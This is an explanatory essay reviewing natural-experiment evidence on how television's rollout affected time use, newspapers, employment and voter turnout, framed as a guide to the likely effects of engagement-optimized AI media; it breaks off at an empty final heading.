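# What the arrival of television predicts about engagement-optimizing AI media

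## How can the effect of television be separated from everything else that changed?

AI media is content that an artificial intelligence system selects or generates for the person who receives it. It includes the video feeds of TikTok and Instagram, where a recommender system (software that ranks existing items by each user's predicted response) picks the next clip. It also includes videos that a model makes from scratch, and chatbots that people use for company or entertainment. Companies commonly tune these systems for engagement, measured by watch time, clicks, replies and return visits. Kapwing, which sells video-editing software, examined 10,742 TikTok videos and classified 59% of those shown to new accounts as AI-generated junk, three times the rate on YouTube Shorts (Constantin, 2026, *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop*). New accounts have no viewing history,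 so a long-standing user's feed may look different.

The journalist Derek Thompson argued in his 2025 essay *Everything Is Television* that nearly every medium is turning into television, by which he meant a continuous flow of episodic video. The term "flow" comes from the critic Raymond Williams, who used it in 1974 to describe how television replaced separate works, such as a book or a play, with an unbroken sequence. Thompson cited a legal brief in which Meta reported that people spend more than 80% of their time on Facebook, and more than 90% on Instagram, watching videos. Most of that video comes from strangers. Thompson also draws on Neil Postman, whose book *Amusing Ourselves to Death* (1985) held that each medium favours its own kind of public conversation, and that television was turning politics and news into performance.

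Thompson wrote a few weeks after Meta introduced Vibes and OpenAI announced Sora, two apps that serve endless AI-generated clips. Sora has been unavailable since 26 April 2026, according to a notice on OpenAI's launch post, *Sora 2 is here* (2025). Other companies are still exploring the idea. Yildirim (2026) reported in *Google Wants to Make AI TV Shows Starring You* that Google has applied for a patent on a television channel whose shows star the viewer, with the viewer's face and voice. The filing does not commit Google to building the channel.

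The comparison is useful only if we know how television affected the people who got it. Thompson relies on the political scientist Robert Putnam, who reported in *Bowling Alone* that people who called television their primary form of entertainment did less of practically every social activity he counted, from volunteering to sending greeting cards. This correlation has an obvious alternative explanation.

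### Why heavy and light viewers make a bad comparison

People choose how much television they watch. Someone who is ill, out of work or recently widowed may watch a lot and go out little, but would go out little even without a television. A simple comparison of heavy and light viewers would wrongly count their staying home as an effect of television. Researchers can adjust for income, age or health if they have measured them, but not for factors nobody recorded.

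*Economic and Social Impacts of the Media*, a survey by DellaVigna and La Ferrara (2015), found this flaw in the large majority of the early research. It discusses Zavodny (2006), who found that young Americans who watched more television scored slightly lower on standardized tests, but that the relationship disappeared when she compared siblings, including twins. Her result does not prove that television is harmless, because even siblings differ in ways that affect both viewing and schoolwork, but it does show how much of a correlation can come from the household. DellaVigna and La Ferrara also argued that the correlational evidence on violence deserves no weight, even though the American Academy of Pediatrics has cited it, because a taste for violence probably leads people both to watch it and to commit it.

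Laboratory experiments isolate the effect of what people watch by randomly assigning them to different film clips. This works well for measuring reactions over the next hour, but researchers cannot randomly assign people to a decade of television. Economists have therefore looked for natural experiments, in which chance, geography or regulation, rather than people's own choices, determines who gets a medium.

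### Licences, mountains and network expansion

The best-known case arose by accident in the United States. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, licensed commercial television from 1 July 1941. Less than a year later the government banned the building of new stations to save materials for the war, and fewer than 20,000 sets were in use during the war. Between 1946 and 1948 the FCC issued over 100 new licences. It then concluded that it had placed stations so close together that their signals interfered. On 30 September 1948 it stopped acting on applications for new stations, according to its *Eighteenth Annual Report* (1953).

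Officials expected this "freeze" to last a few months, but according to Time's *TV Thaw* (1952), it lasted three and a half years while the commission and the industry argued over colour television, wartime scarcities and the shortage of channels. The FCC ended the freeze on 11 April 1952 with a new national plan of 2,053 channel assignments in 1,291 communities. The country then had 108 stations.

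*Television and Voter Turnout* (Gentzkow, 2006) describes how the war and the freeze split American counties into three waves, which got their first station before 1945, between 1945 and 1951, or in 1952 or later. Television also spread fast enough to show up in local statistics. In many markets the share of households with a set rose from zero to 70% in about five years, and the average household with a set watched for more than four hours a day.

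This staggered arrival of a medium in different places is called a rollout, and the American one was far from random. Stations went first to big, rich cities. In Gentzkow's data, the 83 earliest counties had an average income of $2,044 per person, compared with $1,298 in the last wave, and 73% of their eligible citizens had voted in 1940, compared with 55%. Even after the freeze, the FCC gave priority to the larger unserved cities. The two interruptions lengthened the gaps between waves but did little to change their order.

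To get around this, Gentzkow relied on the reach of television signals, roughly 100 miles, which meant that rural counties near a big city got television when the city did. Newton County, Indiana, had 27 people per square mile and no urban population, yet it received television at the same time as Chicago's Cook County, which had 4,726 people per square mile. He could therefore compare rural counties near big cities with similar ones farther away. Market population and income together accounted for 69% of the variation in the year of arrival. After he controlled for them, schooling, age, race, density and past turnout had no significant relationship to the remaining variation. Within some subgroups, such as the least urban third of counties, timing was still correlated with other characteristics.

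Mountains, like regulators, can give similar places different access to television. Price and Dahl describe how a study of Indonesian villages by Olken (2009) used this in *Using Natural Experiments to Study the Impact of Media on the Family* (2012). Two similar villages a short distance apart can get very different reception because a ridge stands between one of them and the transmitter. Olken used a model of signal strength and detailed terrain maps to calculate the signal each village should receive. He then separated out the part predicted by factors such as distance to a major city and elevation, since these also affect how people live. The remaining variation came from accidents of topography. It served as an instrumental variable, an outside cause of viewing that isolates the part of viewing people did not choose.

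The last recurring design follows a single channel or network as it expands. The Brazilian network Globo entered different municipalities between the mid-1960s and the mid-1990s. Cable reached 21 of 180 Indian villages during a three-year survey. Fox News had reached about 20% of US towns by November 2000, depending largely on which local cable companies carried it. Companies choose where to expand, so they may favour places already changing in the direction their programmes would push. In the Indian case, Jensen and Oster (2009) asked cable operators how they picked villages and found that the cost of supply mattered most. They also found that villages that would get cable the next year were not already behaving differently.

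No test can settle whether a natural experiment is valid, because the possible bias comes from factors that weren't measured. Researchers rely on indirect checks, and the most persuasive is usually whether the groups being compared followed the same trend before the medium arrived.

### A worked example

Difference-in-differences compares the change in places that received a medium with the change over the same period in places that had not yet received it. In a hypothetical example, Town A gets a station in 1949. The licensing freeze delays Town B's application, though a few households there pick up a distant signal.

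| Invented figures | 1948 | 1952 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenings out per adult per month, town A | 10.0 | 8.5 | −1.5 |
| Evenings out per adult per month, town B | 8.0 | 7.7 | −0.3 |
| Hours of television per adult per day, town A | 0 | 2.0 | +2.0 |
| Hours of television per adult per day, town B | 0 | 0.4 | +0.4 |

Difference-in-differences estimates television's effect by subtracting town B's change from town A's: −1.5 − (−0.3) = −1.2 evenings out a month. Comparing the towns only in 1952 could suggest that television makes people sociable, because people in the town with a station went out more (8.5 evenings against 7.7). If we looked only at town A, we would attribute its whole drop of 1.5 to television, including whatever was happening everywhere.

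The estimate assumes parallel trends, meaning that town A would also have lost 0.3 without a station. If A was filling up with young families and would have lost 0.9 anyway, the station's effect was −0.6, half the estimate. Nobody can observe town A without television, but the assumption is easier to believe if the two towns followed similar trends for the decade before 1948.

### From the arrival of a station to the effect of an hour

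The figure of −1.2 describes what a station did to a town. To compare television with other media it would help to have an effect per hour, and the usual step is to divide by the difference-in-differences in viewing:

$$\frac{-1.5-(-0.3)}{2.0-0.4}=\frac{-1.2}{1.6}=-0.75$$

An extra daily hour of television reduces evenings out by three-quarters of an evening per month. The calculation behind this estimate is common in economics. *Fuzzy Differences-in-Differences* (de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille, 2015) found it or a close variant in 10.1% of the papers that the *American Economic Review* published between 2010 and 2012. It is valid under conditions that people often overlook.

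The station must affect evenings out only through viewing. Picchetti (2026) states this assumption at the start of his analysis in *Design-Based Inference for Fuzzy Difference-in-Differences*, but it is doubtful for television. If half the bowling team stays home to watch, the other half loses its game whether or not it owns a set. This is an externality, a loss that falls on people other than the viewer. The ratio of −0.75 then still describes the effect of an hour of average viewing on a town, but it overstates the effect of an hour on the individual viewer.

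If both towns have started watching, an hour of viewing must also have about the same effect in each. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille showed that when viewing rises in the comparison group too, the ratio is a weighted difference between the two groups' effects. With the figures above, it equals 1.25 times the hourly effect in A minus 0.25 times the hourly effect in B. Suppose an hour of viewing reduces evenings out by half an evening in A and by three in B, perhaps because B's few viewers were its keenest club-goers. The ratio is then 1.25 × (−0.5) − 0.25 × (−3) = +0.125, so television would appear to increase evenings out even though it reduced them in both towns.

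If some people were already watching before the station arrived, the effect of television on them must also stay constant over the period, or changes in that effect will bias the ratio. *Instrumented Difference-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2024) avoids this requirement by assuming parallel trends in the outcomes people would have had without the new station, given their existing viewing, rather than in the outcomes they would have had with no viewing.

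Most of these difficulties are smaller when nobody watched beforehand and the comparison places still cannot watch, as was nearly the case in 1948, than when a country with five channels adds a sixth. Gentzkow made the related point that one more station barely changes how much people watch. The estimated effect is a ratio with that change in its denominator, so when the change is close to zero, the estimate can take almost any value. Picchetti proposes a test that remains valid in that case, though it sometimes gives a range of possible effects with no upper or lower bound.

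### Displacement and content

An estimate of television's effect per hour does not show how watching produced that effect. La Ferrara (2015), in *Mass Media and Social Change*, distinguished three channels. Media can give people information that changes their beliefs. They can change what people want, often through role models. For example, a viewer who has long known that smoking is harmful may quit only when a favourite character does. Media also take time from other activities. La Ferrara noted that the first two channels are both persuasion and that researchers can rarely tell them apart, so it makes sense to group them as content effects, which come from what a medium shows. The third is displacement, which comes from the activities a medium replaces.

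Studies of violent films show why it matters whether an effect comes from the content or from the time spent watching. In laboratories, people who watch a violent clip become more aggressive than people who watch a peaceful one. But Dahl and DellaVigna (2009) found that violent crime fell on US weekends when a violent blockbuster was in cinemas, by around 1.2% in the evening hours for every million people who went. Price and Dahl reconcile the results by noting that the laboratory experiments change only the content, whereas a cinema trip also takes up two hours that people might otherwise spend drinking in a bar.

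DellaVigna and La Ferrara put this into a formula. If a medium becomes slightly more attractive, the change in some outcome *Y*, such as crime or test scores, is

$$s\,(\alpha-\bar{\alpha})$$

where *s* is the share of time that people give the medium, α is the effect of time spent on it, and ᾱ is the average effect of everything people do with their time, weighted by how much they do it. The sign depends on the bracket. Television can be bad for reading and still raise reading scores among children whose alternative was worse. Two groups can watch the same programme and move in opposite directions because they gave up different things to see it. When only the content changes, as when a soap opera unexpectedly introduces a gay couple, viewing time stays put and the whole effect comes from content.

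Television content can also have opposite effects in different places, even when displacement plays no part. Braga (2007) found that Albanians who lived closer to Italian transmitters, and so saw Italian television during and after a closed communist regime, were more likely to emigrate. Farré and Fasani (2013) found that exposure to private television in Indonesia reduced migration within the country. La Ferrara suggests that Albanians had thought too poorly of market economies and Indonesians had expected too much from moving, and that each audience corrected its error. This explanation is plausible but untested, because neither study measured those expectations.

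La Ferrara's model also includes the viewer's choice of how much to watch. Let *T* be a person's time, *h* the hours spent on media and *e* the educational content of the programmes. The social outcome is *Y* = *m*(*e*)·*h* + (*T* − *h*), where *m*(*e*) is how much good an hour of media does relative to an hour of anything else. More educational content raises *m* but makes programmes less fun, so people watch less. In this model, a government that wants to improve *Y* should therefore choose a moderate amount of educational content, while a broadcaster that cares only about *h* would choose none.

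### What a rollout cannot show

Difference-in-differences removes any change that both groups share, including changes that television caused. Suppose television altered how national parties campaign, or took money away from a national federation that ran clubs in both towns. Town B would be affected even if nobody there owned a set, and the calculation would subtract that effect as background. Postman argues that television changed the public conversation of a whole country, so the rollout studies can neither confirm nor refute him.

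Effects that grow over time create a subtler problem. Suppose town B gets its station in 1953 and loses 1.2 evenings out by 1957 as a result. Over the same years, the loss in town A grows from 1.2 to 2.4. A researcher who uses A as the comparison for B sees equal falls in both towns and concludes that television did nothing. Goodman-Bacon (2021), in *Difference-in-differences with variation in treatment timing*, proved that the standard regression for staggered arrivals averages over all such pairs of groups, including the misleading ones. The regression therefore has a clear causal meaning only if effects stay constant once they begin.

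Television's effects probably did grow, as Gentzkow argued at the time, because programmes improved, sets spread gradually from house to house, and political knowledge declines slowly. He let the effect grow linearly from the year of the first station, which deals with the problem if the growth was linear and similar everywhere. Newer methods compare each place only with places that did not yet have television. They discard data and so give less precise estimates, and *When can we get away with using the two-way fixed effects regression?* (2025) proposes tests for when the older regression is adequate. It probably is if the effect follows the same path in every wave of places that received television.

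The evidence is also a selected sample of television's possible effects. Researchers can study only the settings where an accident of timing or terrain coincides with good records. DellaVigna and La Ferrara knew of no credible estimate of the long-run effect of media violence, because violent programmes had been widespread for too long, and they saw no usable variation in total television exposure in the United States in recent decades. In the settings that can be studied, researchers can test one rollout's effect on turnout, test scores, divorce, crime and a dozen other outcomes, and null results are harder to publish. The published effects are therefore likely to be somewhat larger than the typical effect.

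## How much time did television take, and from what?

Americans owned about a quarter of a million television sets in 1948 and 17 million in 1952, according to *Media Competition and News Diets* (Angelucci, Cagé and Sinkinson, 2020). Most of that growth came during the FCC's freeze. Stations that already had permission could still open, and anyone within range of a station could buy a set.

Gentzkow reports that television broadcasts reached half of the American population by 1950, but only about 13% of households in places with a station had a set. In the 25 largest metropolitan areas, ownership rose from 20% of households in 1950 to 80% in 1955. By 1960, 87% of all American households had a television.

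Households with television already had it on for more than four and a half hours a day in 1950. This rose to between five and five and a half hours in 1960 and more than six by 1975. The later increase came after ownership had levelled off, as households acquired more and better sets. The number of homes with more than one set more than tripled in the 1960s, and the share of television households with a colour set rose from under 1% in 1960 to over half in 1972.

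### One set, several viewers

These figures are for households, and no one person may have watched for that long. In an invented family of four, the children watch from four until six, and their mother cooks within earshot for the second hour. Both parents watch from eight until half past ten, and the children join them for the first half-hour. The set has been on for four and a half hours, but each person has watched for two and a half, or three and a half for the mother if we count the hour she spent cooking.

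Researchers use time diaries to learn how much one person watches and what that person would otherwise be doing. Respondents list each activity in a single day with its start and end times. If they did two things at once, usually only the main one counts, so the mother's hour at the stove is recorded as cooking. Diaries therefore give lower viewing times than meters attached to sets, and the gap is widest for people who leave the television on in the background.

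Diaries also show that viewing rose after nearly everyone had a set. Gentzkow cites the time-use researchers John Robinson and Geoffrey Godbey, who found that Americans' daily viewing was 50% higher in 1995 than in 1965. A licensing freeze could not have caused that rise, since hardly any place was still waiting for its first station. Robinson and Godbey also found that Americans had gained free time over those decades, and that television absorbed most of it. Viewing that fills newly free time takes nothing away from what people did before, though it does replace whatever they might have started doing.

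### What people gave up

The broadest evidence on television's early years comes from a 1965 study in which researchers in twelve countries collected diaries using a common method. People with a television spent less time on radio, the cinema, reading, sleep and visiting friends than people without one.

Owners chose to buy a set, so comparing them with non-owners has the same weakness as comparing heavy and light viewers. Including many countries helps a little. Homes without television were already unusual in the United States in 1965 but ordinary in some of the other countries, so non-owners there were less likely to be unusual in other ways.

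Other researchers asked television owners to compare their current activities with those of four years earlier, and *The Age of Television* (Bogart, 1956) reports the answers. This method avoids comparing different people, but it relies on memory and lacks a comparison group.

Still, the losses follow a pattern that a bare correlation would not lead us to expect. Media researchers explain it with functional equivalence, the idea that a new medium displaces whatever meets the same need less well. Radio and television dramas both offer a free story at home in the evening, but television adds pictures, so radio drama loses its audience. A cinema offers a better picture, but people have to buy a ticket and travel there. The idea also predicts that an older medium should survive where it still meets a need better. Radio lost the evening in the living room, but it still has the advantage when people's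 eyes are busy, and 87% of adults in Britain listen to live radio every week, according to the media regulator Ofcom (2026).

Gentzkow uses similar reasoning to explain why American newspaper circulation per head turned sharply downward when television arrived but showed no comparable downturn when radio did. He suggests that people can read a newspaper while listening to the radio, but can't easily read one while watching television.

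Television competed with live performers for people's evenings. Koenig (2021), in *Technical Change and Superstar Effects*, used the American rollout to study entertainers' earnings. The launch of a local station helped the biggest stars and hurt performers below that level. Earnings are less direct evidence about audiences than time diaries, but this evidence doesn't depend on comparing television owners with non-owners.

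Television also took time from sleep, even though people don't sleep to be entertained. The most likely explanation is that sleep is easy to postpone, because no employer or teacher enforces an adult's bedtime. Visits to neighbours are easy to postpone for the same reason. An activity therefore seems to have been more likely to lose time to television if it offered a similar pleasure, or if only the person doing it protected the time for it. Paid work should have been hard to displace because employers set its hours.

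### Newspapers in towns that got a station

The diary studies measure minutes, but not what happened to the businesses that lost them. Angelucci and his colleagues followed 1,963 American daily newspapers from 1944 to 1964, concentrating on mid-sized places, some of which got television before the freeze and others after it. They calculated each station's reach from the terrain and the height, power and channel of its transmitter, and counted a newspaper's town as exposed if its centre was within range. One station usually covered several towns, each with its own paper, and in 82% of the yearly observations a town had only one paper.

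After television entered, newspaper circulation fell by 3.1% and subscription prices by 3.3%, which together imply that a typical paper's income from subscribers dropped by about 6%. The fall in circulation understates the fall in demand, since some readers presumably stayed because the paper got cheaper. Circulation also counts only copies, so it would not show a family that kept its subscription but spent ten minutes on the paper instead of forty.

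The details fit functional equivalence well. The losses were concentrated among evening papers, about 80% of all papers, which people read at a time when they could now watch television. Evening papers also sold 3.9% less national advertising, while their local advertising held up. Procter & Gamble could move its soap advertisements to a network programme, but stations carried almost no advertising for local shops. Advertising rates fell by 2%.

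Angelucci and colleagues counted the stories in 102 evening papers with digitised archives, using four issues of each per year from 1946 to 1955. After television arrived, the total number of stories fell by 6.6% and the number of original local stories fell by 10.1%. The average issue had 120 stories, 61 of them original local ones, so it lost roughly eight stories, six of them local. National stories from the wire services barely changed. This is surprising because television news at the time was mostly national. If papers had simply lost whatever television duplicated, they should have cut national news and kept local news.

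Angelucci and his colleagues explain this by treating a newspaper as a bundle, in which each part helps to pay for the others. Two invented readers illustrate their model. Anna would pay four cents for local news and one for national news, while Ben would pay one cent for local and four for national. A paper that sells both together for five cents earns ten cents. Without local news it would earn only four, by selling national news to Ben. Local news therefore adds six cents of revenue, and an owner will print it if it costs five. Once television gives both readers national news for free, the most the paper can earn from local news is four cents, by selling it to Anna. That no longer covers the cost, so the owner drops local news even though Anna and Ben want it as much as before.

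The cuts support this model but don't prove it. A paper that had simply lost advertising revenue might also have dropped the stories that needed its own reporters and kept the wire copy it already subscribed to. Either way, someone who never owned a television and still read the paper every evening got less local news because the neighbours had bought sets. This externality, which a time diary would miss, is one reason television might have affected how many people voted.

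The percentages are averages across places that got television, from a period when stations could rarely afford to produce local news. They probably don't show how a local station affects a newspaper once the station has its own reporters and sells airtime to local shops.

### Older people retired a little sooner

Economists had reason to think that better entertainment would reduce how much people work, because it makes time off more enjoyable. Earlier models built on this reasoning implied that the effect would be substantial.

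Fenton and Koenig (2025), in *Labor Supply and Entertainment Innovations*, combined Social Security work histories with the signal strength of stations across the United States during the rollout to test whether television reduced work. They found that the launch of a station reduced the probability of working by around 0.3 percentage points, or three people in every thousand.

Nearly all of this came from older workers. *Entertainment technology and work behavior* (2025), the American Economic Association's summary of the paper, shows that employment among people over 50 fell by about 0.3 points after a launch and kept falling in the following years. For people under 50, the estimate is about a third as large and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Retirement rates rose by 0.25 points, equivalent to retiring about two months earlier on average.

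That is a small response, given that sets were on for more than four hours a day. The estimates only measure whether people worked at all, so some may have refused overtime to get home for a favourite programme. The pattern by age makes sense. A 35-year-old with a mortgage and a fixed shift can't exchange half an hour of work for half an hour of television. Many people nearing retirement do choose between a job and a day at home, and television made the day at home better. Social Security pensions also grew more generous in these years, but they did so nationwide, so comparing places with and without a station should largely remove that effect.

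### British mothers worked more

A British study found that more television raised employment. Nieto (2020), in *Television and the Labour Supply*, used the switch from analogue to digital broadcasting between 2008 and 2012, which increased the number of channels available through an ordinary aerial from five to forty. Each area's switch date depended on its local transmitter. Two public-interest bodies set the schedule according to the physical features of masts built in the 1960s and 1970s, which had little to do with the local job market. Nieto linked the dates for more than 40,000 small areas to a survey that interviewed the same people every year.

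After the switch, the probability of having a job rose by 0.6 percentage points, from an average of 56.3%. Mothers accounted for the rise. Their employment increased by 2.4 points, while that of fathers and people without children did not change measurably. The new jobs were part-time or self-employed, and the published version, *Television and the Labor Supply* (Nieto Castro, 2025), emphasizes part-time work.

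Nieto attributes the employment effect to television keeping children occupied. Children in poorer families watched up to 22 minutes more on weekdays, while richer families, who were more likely to have cable or satellite already, saw no such rise. The employment effect was largest for parents without a partner and grew with the number of children. It was concentrated among parents of children aged five to nine, who are at school for most of the day but need an adult around afterwards. Mothers also did 0.74 fewer hours of housework a week, out of an average of 16.8.

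Some links in this chain have better evidence than others. The survey recorded children's viewing in broad bands such as "1–3 hours", so the 22 minutes is approximate. Less housework might be a result of having a job rather than a cause. Nieto also checked people who had no television, whom the switch should not have affected, and reported no significant effect. But that group supplied only 1,852 observations, and the estimate was so imprecise that the check was unlikely to detect an effect even if there was one. It is more convincing that employment showed no trend before each area's switch and rose just after it, and that the result held when he compared only areas within the same local authority.

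The mix of programmes, from soap operas to news, stayed the same through the transition, while total viewing in Britain rose by about 10%. This makes it more likely that the effect came from time spent watching and not from what the new channels showed. Adults who watched more read less, as we would expect from the early diaries.

The American and British results are compatible because television affected different people in each. It made time at home more enjoyable for a 62-year-old worker, so giving up that time for a wage became less attractive. For the mother of a six-year-old, it took over some of the childcare she had been doing, so taking paid work became easier.

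The starting points also differed. Fenton and Koenig studied the years when television was new, and a retired person in 1950 gained a new way to spend the day. A retired person in Britain in 2008 already had five channels, and 35 more probably added little. Young children may have gained more from the extra channels, since they could now find something to watch at any hour after school.

Television may also have helped some American mothers take paid jobs. More mothers of school-age children took such jobs during the 1950s, though they had many other reasons to do so. Fenton and Koenig's estimate for people under 50 is near zero, but it averages men and women together, so it could miss an effect on mothers.

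### How long people watch now

Americans still spend more leisure time on television than on anything else. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026), which interviewed about 6,100 people, found that people aged 15 and over averaged 2.6 hours of viewing a day in 2025. That is half of all leisure time, or about 950 hours a year. The survey counts only main activities, so it leaves out television that is on during dinner. It also has no data for six weeks in October and November 2025, when the government shut down.

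The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Americans age 15 and over read for an average of 16 minutes* (2026) shows that the average varies widely by age.

| Age | Television (minutes a day) | Games and leisure computer use | Reading for pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15–24 | 106 | 79 | 10 |
| 25–34 | 113 | 55 | 10 |
| 35–44 | 106 | 26 | 13 |
| 45–54 | 136 | 23 | 13 |
| 55–64 | 184 | 16 | 13 |
| 65 and over | 258 | 27 | 32 |

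People over 65 watch more than four hours of television a day, about two and a half times as much as teenagers and young adults. Part of the reason must be that retirement gives them more free time. Another part may be that they grew up with television as their main entertainment and kept the habit, while young people have moved to other screens. A single year's figures can't separate these two explanations. If retirement is the main cause, today's 20-year-olds will watch a lot of television in 2070, but they won't if the cause is mainly habit.

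What counts as television has also changed. Fortune (2012) reported Nielsen figures showing that traditional viewing at the end of 2011 was only 46 minutes below the year before, out of more than 153 hours. Those figures left out anyone who streamed Netflix to the same screen. In May 2025 Americans spent more time watching streaming services than broadcast and cable combined for the first time, and by June the gap had widened considerably, according to Fortune (2025). *US Time Spent With Media 2026*, from the market research firm eMarketer, forecast that adults would watch 2 hours 14 minutes of traditional television a day in 2026, its last year as the country's leading medium. eMarketer's *US Time Spent With Media H2 2026 Update* (2026) put generative AI platforms at 16 minutes.

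In Britain, too, broadcasters have lost viewers while people have watched more YouTube on their television sets. Ofcom found that 70% of people watched at least 15 minutes of traditional broadcasters' programmes in an average week of 2025, live or on demand, down from 78% in 2022. The share fell even among people over 75. Over the same period, daily viewing of YouTube on television sets rose from 9 minutes a person to 19.

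## Did television reduce voting?

Early broadcasters expected television to bring citizens closer to their government. In 1962 Frank Stanton, the president of CBS, called it a "new direct and sensitive link between Washington and the people". Over the next decade or so, turnout fell sharply. In the 1980s and 1990s a smaller share of eligible Americans voted for president than in any decade since the 1920s. This was puzzling because Americans had become richer and better educated, and people with more money and education vote more.

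The staggered rollout of stations makes it possible to test whether television was responsible.

### Turnout in 3,081 counties

Gentzkow collected turnout in congressional elections between 1940 and 1972 for 3,081 American counties. He estimated an equation of this form:

$$Y_{it}=\alpha_i+\delta_{rt}+\gamma\,TV_{it}+\beta X_{it}+\varepsilon_{it}$$

Here *Y* is the percentage of eligible citizens in county *i* who voted in year *t*. α is a constant for each county, which removes permanent differences between counties, such as a long tradition of voting. δ is a constant for each region in each election year, which removes changes that affected a whole region at once, such as the return of Black voters to the polls in the South. *X* holds other county characteristics and the closeness of the race, and ε is the variation that the other terms don't explain.

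*TV* counts the years since the county's first station opened. A county that got television in 1949 scores 0 in 1948, 1 in 1950 and 5 in 1954, while a county that got it in 1953 scores 0, 0 and 1 in those years. The coefficient of interest, γ, is the change in turnout for each year of television. This is difference-in-differences with an effect that grows by the same amount every year.

If television lowers turnout in this way, the gap between early and late counties should widen while only the early ones have television and stop widening once all of them do. This is roughly what happened. Between 1944 and 1950, turnout in the earliest counties fell by 0.40 percentage points a year relative to the counties that got television last. After 1952 the relative trend was close to zero. Turnout in the middle wave of counties fell by 0.11 points a year and then also levelled off. That decline began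 in 1946, slightly before most of their stations opened in 1948 or 1949, but the timing is hard to judge because elections come only every two years.

With only county and region terms included, each year of television was associated with a 0.42-point drop in turnout. The estimate shrinks to 0.14 points when Gentzkow adds demographic controls and lets turnout trends vary with a county's population, income and 1940 turnout. About two-thirds of the original estimate therefore reflected differences between counties that got television earlier and those that got it later. Since the differences he could measure explained that much, ones he couldn't measure might explain some of the rest.

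Two of his checks make this less likely. The result barely changed when he also let urban, dense or non-white counties follow their own turnout trends. He also sorted the counties into thirds by population, density, urbanization, income, schooling and past turnout, and ran a simpler version of the analysis within each third. All 18 estimates were negative, and 17 were statistically significant. The effect was largest in the most sparsely populated third, where turnout should have fallen little if some change in big-city life had caused the decline.

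### How much of the decline was television?

Television lowered turnout by about 2 percentage points per decade in off-year elections, which fall halfway between presidential ones. In presidential years the estimated drop was 0.7 points per decade, too small to distinguish from zero.

Gentzkow used these rates to calculate what turnout would have been by 1970 if television had never arrived. His preferred model implies that television lowered turnout outside the South by 5.6 points in off-year elections and 3.1 points in presidential ones. Between the 1950s and the last two decades of the century, average turnout fell by 11 points in off-year elections and 13 points in presidential ones, so by this estimate television accounts for half of the off-year decline and about a quarter of the presidential one.

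These shares are much less certain than the existence of an effect. In other reasonable versions of the model, the off-year loss ranges from 4.1 to 9.5 points and the presidential loss from 1.3 to 6.2. The totals depend on how quickly the effect wears off, and the data hardly constrain this. The effect would fade out after 6 years in one version and after 93 in another. With this design, it is hard to distinguish a county where the effect faded from one where it was always small.

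### What voters stopped hearing about

Television carried political news, but it may still have reduced voters' interest in politics. Gentzkow argues that it made information a little easier to get and entertainment much easier, so people moved towards the entertainment. Television also carried little news. Until 1963 the evening bulletins on NBC and CBS lasted fifteen minutes, and the full text of a national newscast would have filled three columns of a newspaper's front page. Local stations typically scheduled half an hour of news, but sport and weather took up twenty minutes of it. Network radio carried about seven times as much regular news as network television in the early 1950s, but the average household's radio listening fell from four hours a day in 1950 to just over two in 1955.

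A survey of 1,899 people around the 1952 election shows how television affected where people got campaign news. The licensing freeze had only just ended, so some people could get a signal while many similar people could not. People in counties with television were 11 percentage points less likely to have read about the campaign in a newspaper and 28 points less likely to have heard about it on the radio.

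People with television also knew less about the candidates. Interviewers asked people who planned to vote whom they would choose for the House of Representatives, without offering names. Only 26% named someone who was running, and living in a county with television made people 25 percentage points less likely to do so. There was no clear effect on knowledge of candidates for senator or governor, who run across a whole state and so get more airtime. When interviewed again after the election, people with television were less likely to name the candidates they had voted for, by 34 points for the House, 24 for the Senate and 11 for governor, though the difference for governor could be due to chance.

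The sizes of these gaps are very uncertain. The margin of error on the first House estimate runs from about 2 to 47 points. The survey also took place only once, so Gentzkow could not compare the same counties before and after television. The order of the gaps is more informative. Television reduced knowledge most for the most local race, and it reduced turnout most in off-year elections, when local races matter most.

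He tested the same idea with geography. A station whose signal reaches twenty congressional districts can give each race only a little time, while a station that reaches one or two can cover them properly. In markets with about six more districts than average, television's effect on off-year turnout was 18% larger. The number of districts made no difference in presidential years, when every viewer faces the same choice. These results fit the explanation well. But the explanation also implies that people in markets with many districts should know less about their candidates, and in the 1952 survey they were no worse at naming them.

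A newspaper strike provides a more direct comparison. When Pittsburgh lost its papers for eight months in 1992, residents could still watch television. The political scientist Jeffery Mondak found that they knew less about the House campaign than similar people in a nearby county, but just as much about the presidential race.

People who never bought a set could lose information too, because their evening papers had cut local stories.

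### Canada's one-station districts

The American evidence can't separate the effect of television itself from the effect of its content, because nearly every station carried the same kind of national programming. Canada allows a comparison between public and private stations. When television started there in September 1952, the government wanted a national network quickly, before viewers grew used to American programmes, so it allowed only one station in each area. Some places got a public station run by the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation (CBC), others got a private one, and none had both until 1958.

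Public and private stations both showed the CBC's national programmes, but only the private stations added local news (Brock University, *Economics Professor Andrew Dickens Examines How Local TV News Shapes Political Engagement*, 2026). The CBC's mission was to build a shared Canadian identity, and it made most of its programmes in a few big cities. Private owners wanted profit, and local news was popular and cheap to make. In *From Couch to Poll*, Bühler and Dickens (2024) used old programme schedules to measure the difference. In prime time, private stations showed 40 minutes of locally produced information for every hour of nationally produced information, and public stations showed 18. Both showed about the same amount of entertainment.

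Bühler and Dickens followed 263 electoral districts through seven general elections between 1935 and 1958. A district near Toronto would have received an early signal under almost any plan, and such districts might differ from the rest in other ways. They therefore reshuffled the transmitters' opening dates 500 times and averaged the signal each district would have received. They controlled for this average, so their estimate depends on whether a district got better or worse reception than expected for its location.

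Public television lowered turnout by 2.1 percentage points relative to districts without television, according to *National Content, Local Consequences* (2026), a 190researchblog summary of the published version of the study. Turnout did not measurably change in districts with private stations.

This doesn't fit well with the idea that entertainment alone kept people from voting. Private stations showed as much entertainment as public ones, and Bühler and Dickens found that newspaper circulation fell at a similar rate in both kinds of district. But people with a private station got local news from television instead.

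However, the government did not assign station types at random. It reserved the areas it had already chosen for the CBC, including Montreal and Toronto, and left the rest to private applicants. The expected-signal control accounts for where and when a signal arrived, but it probably does less to rule out other differences between places with public stations and places with private ones. Turnout was similar in both before television, which eases this concern somewhat.

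Members of Parliament from districts with public television also made less local speeches, by 0.29 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary), and voted with their party more often. 190researchblog also reports that sitting members gained about 11% more from incumbency. The 2024 version found no incumbency advantage, so this result seems to depend on how the researchers measure it.

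### Is public television good for turnout?

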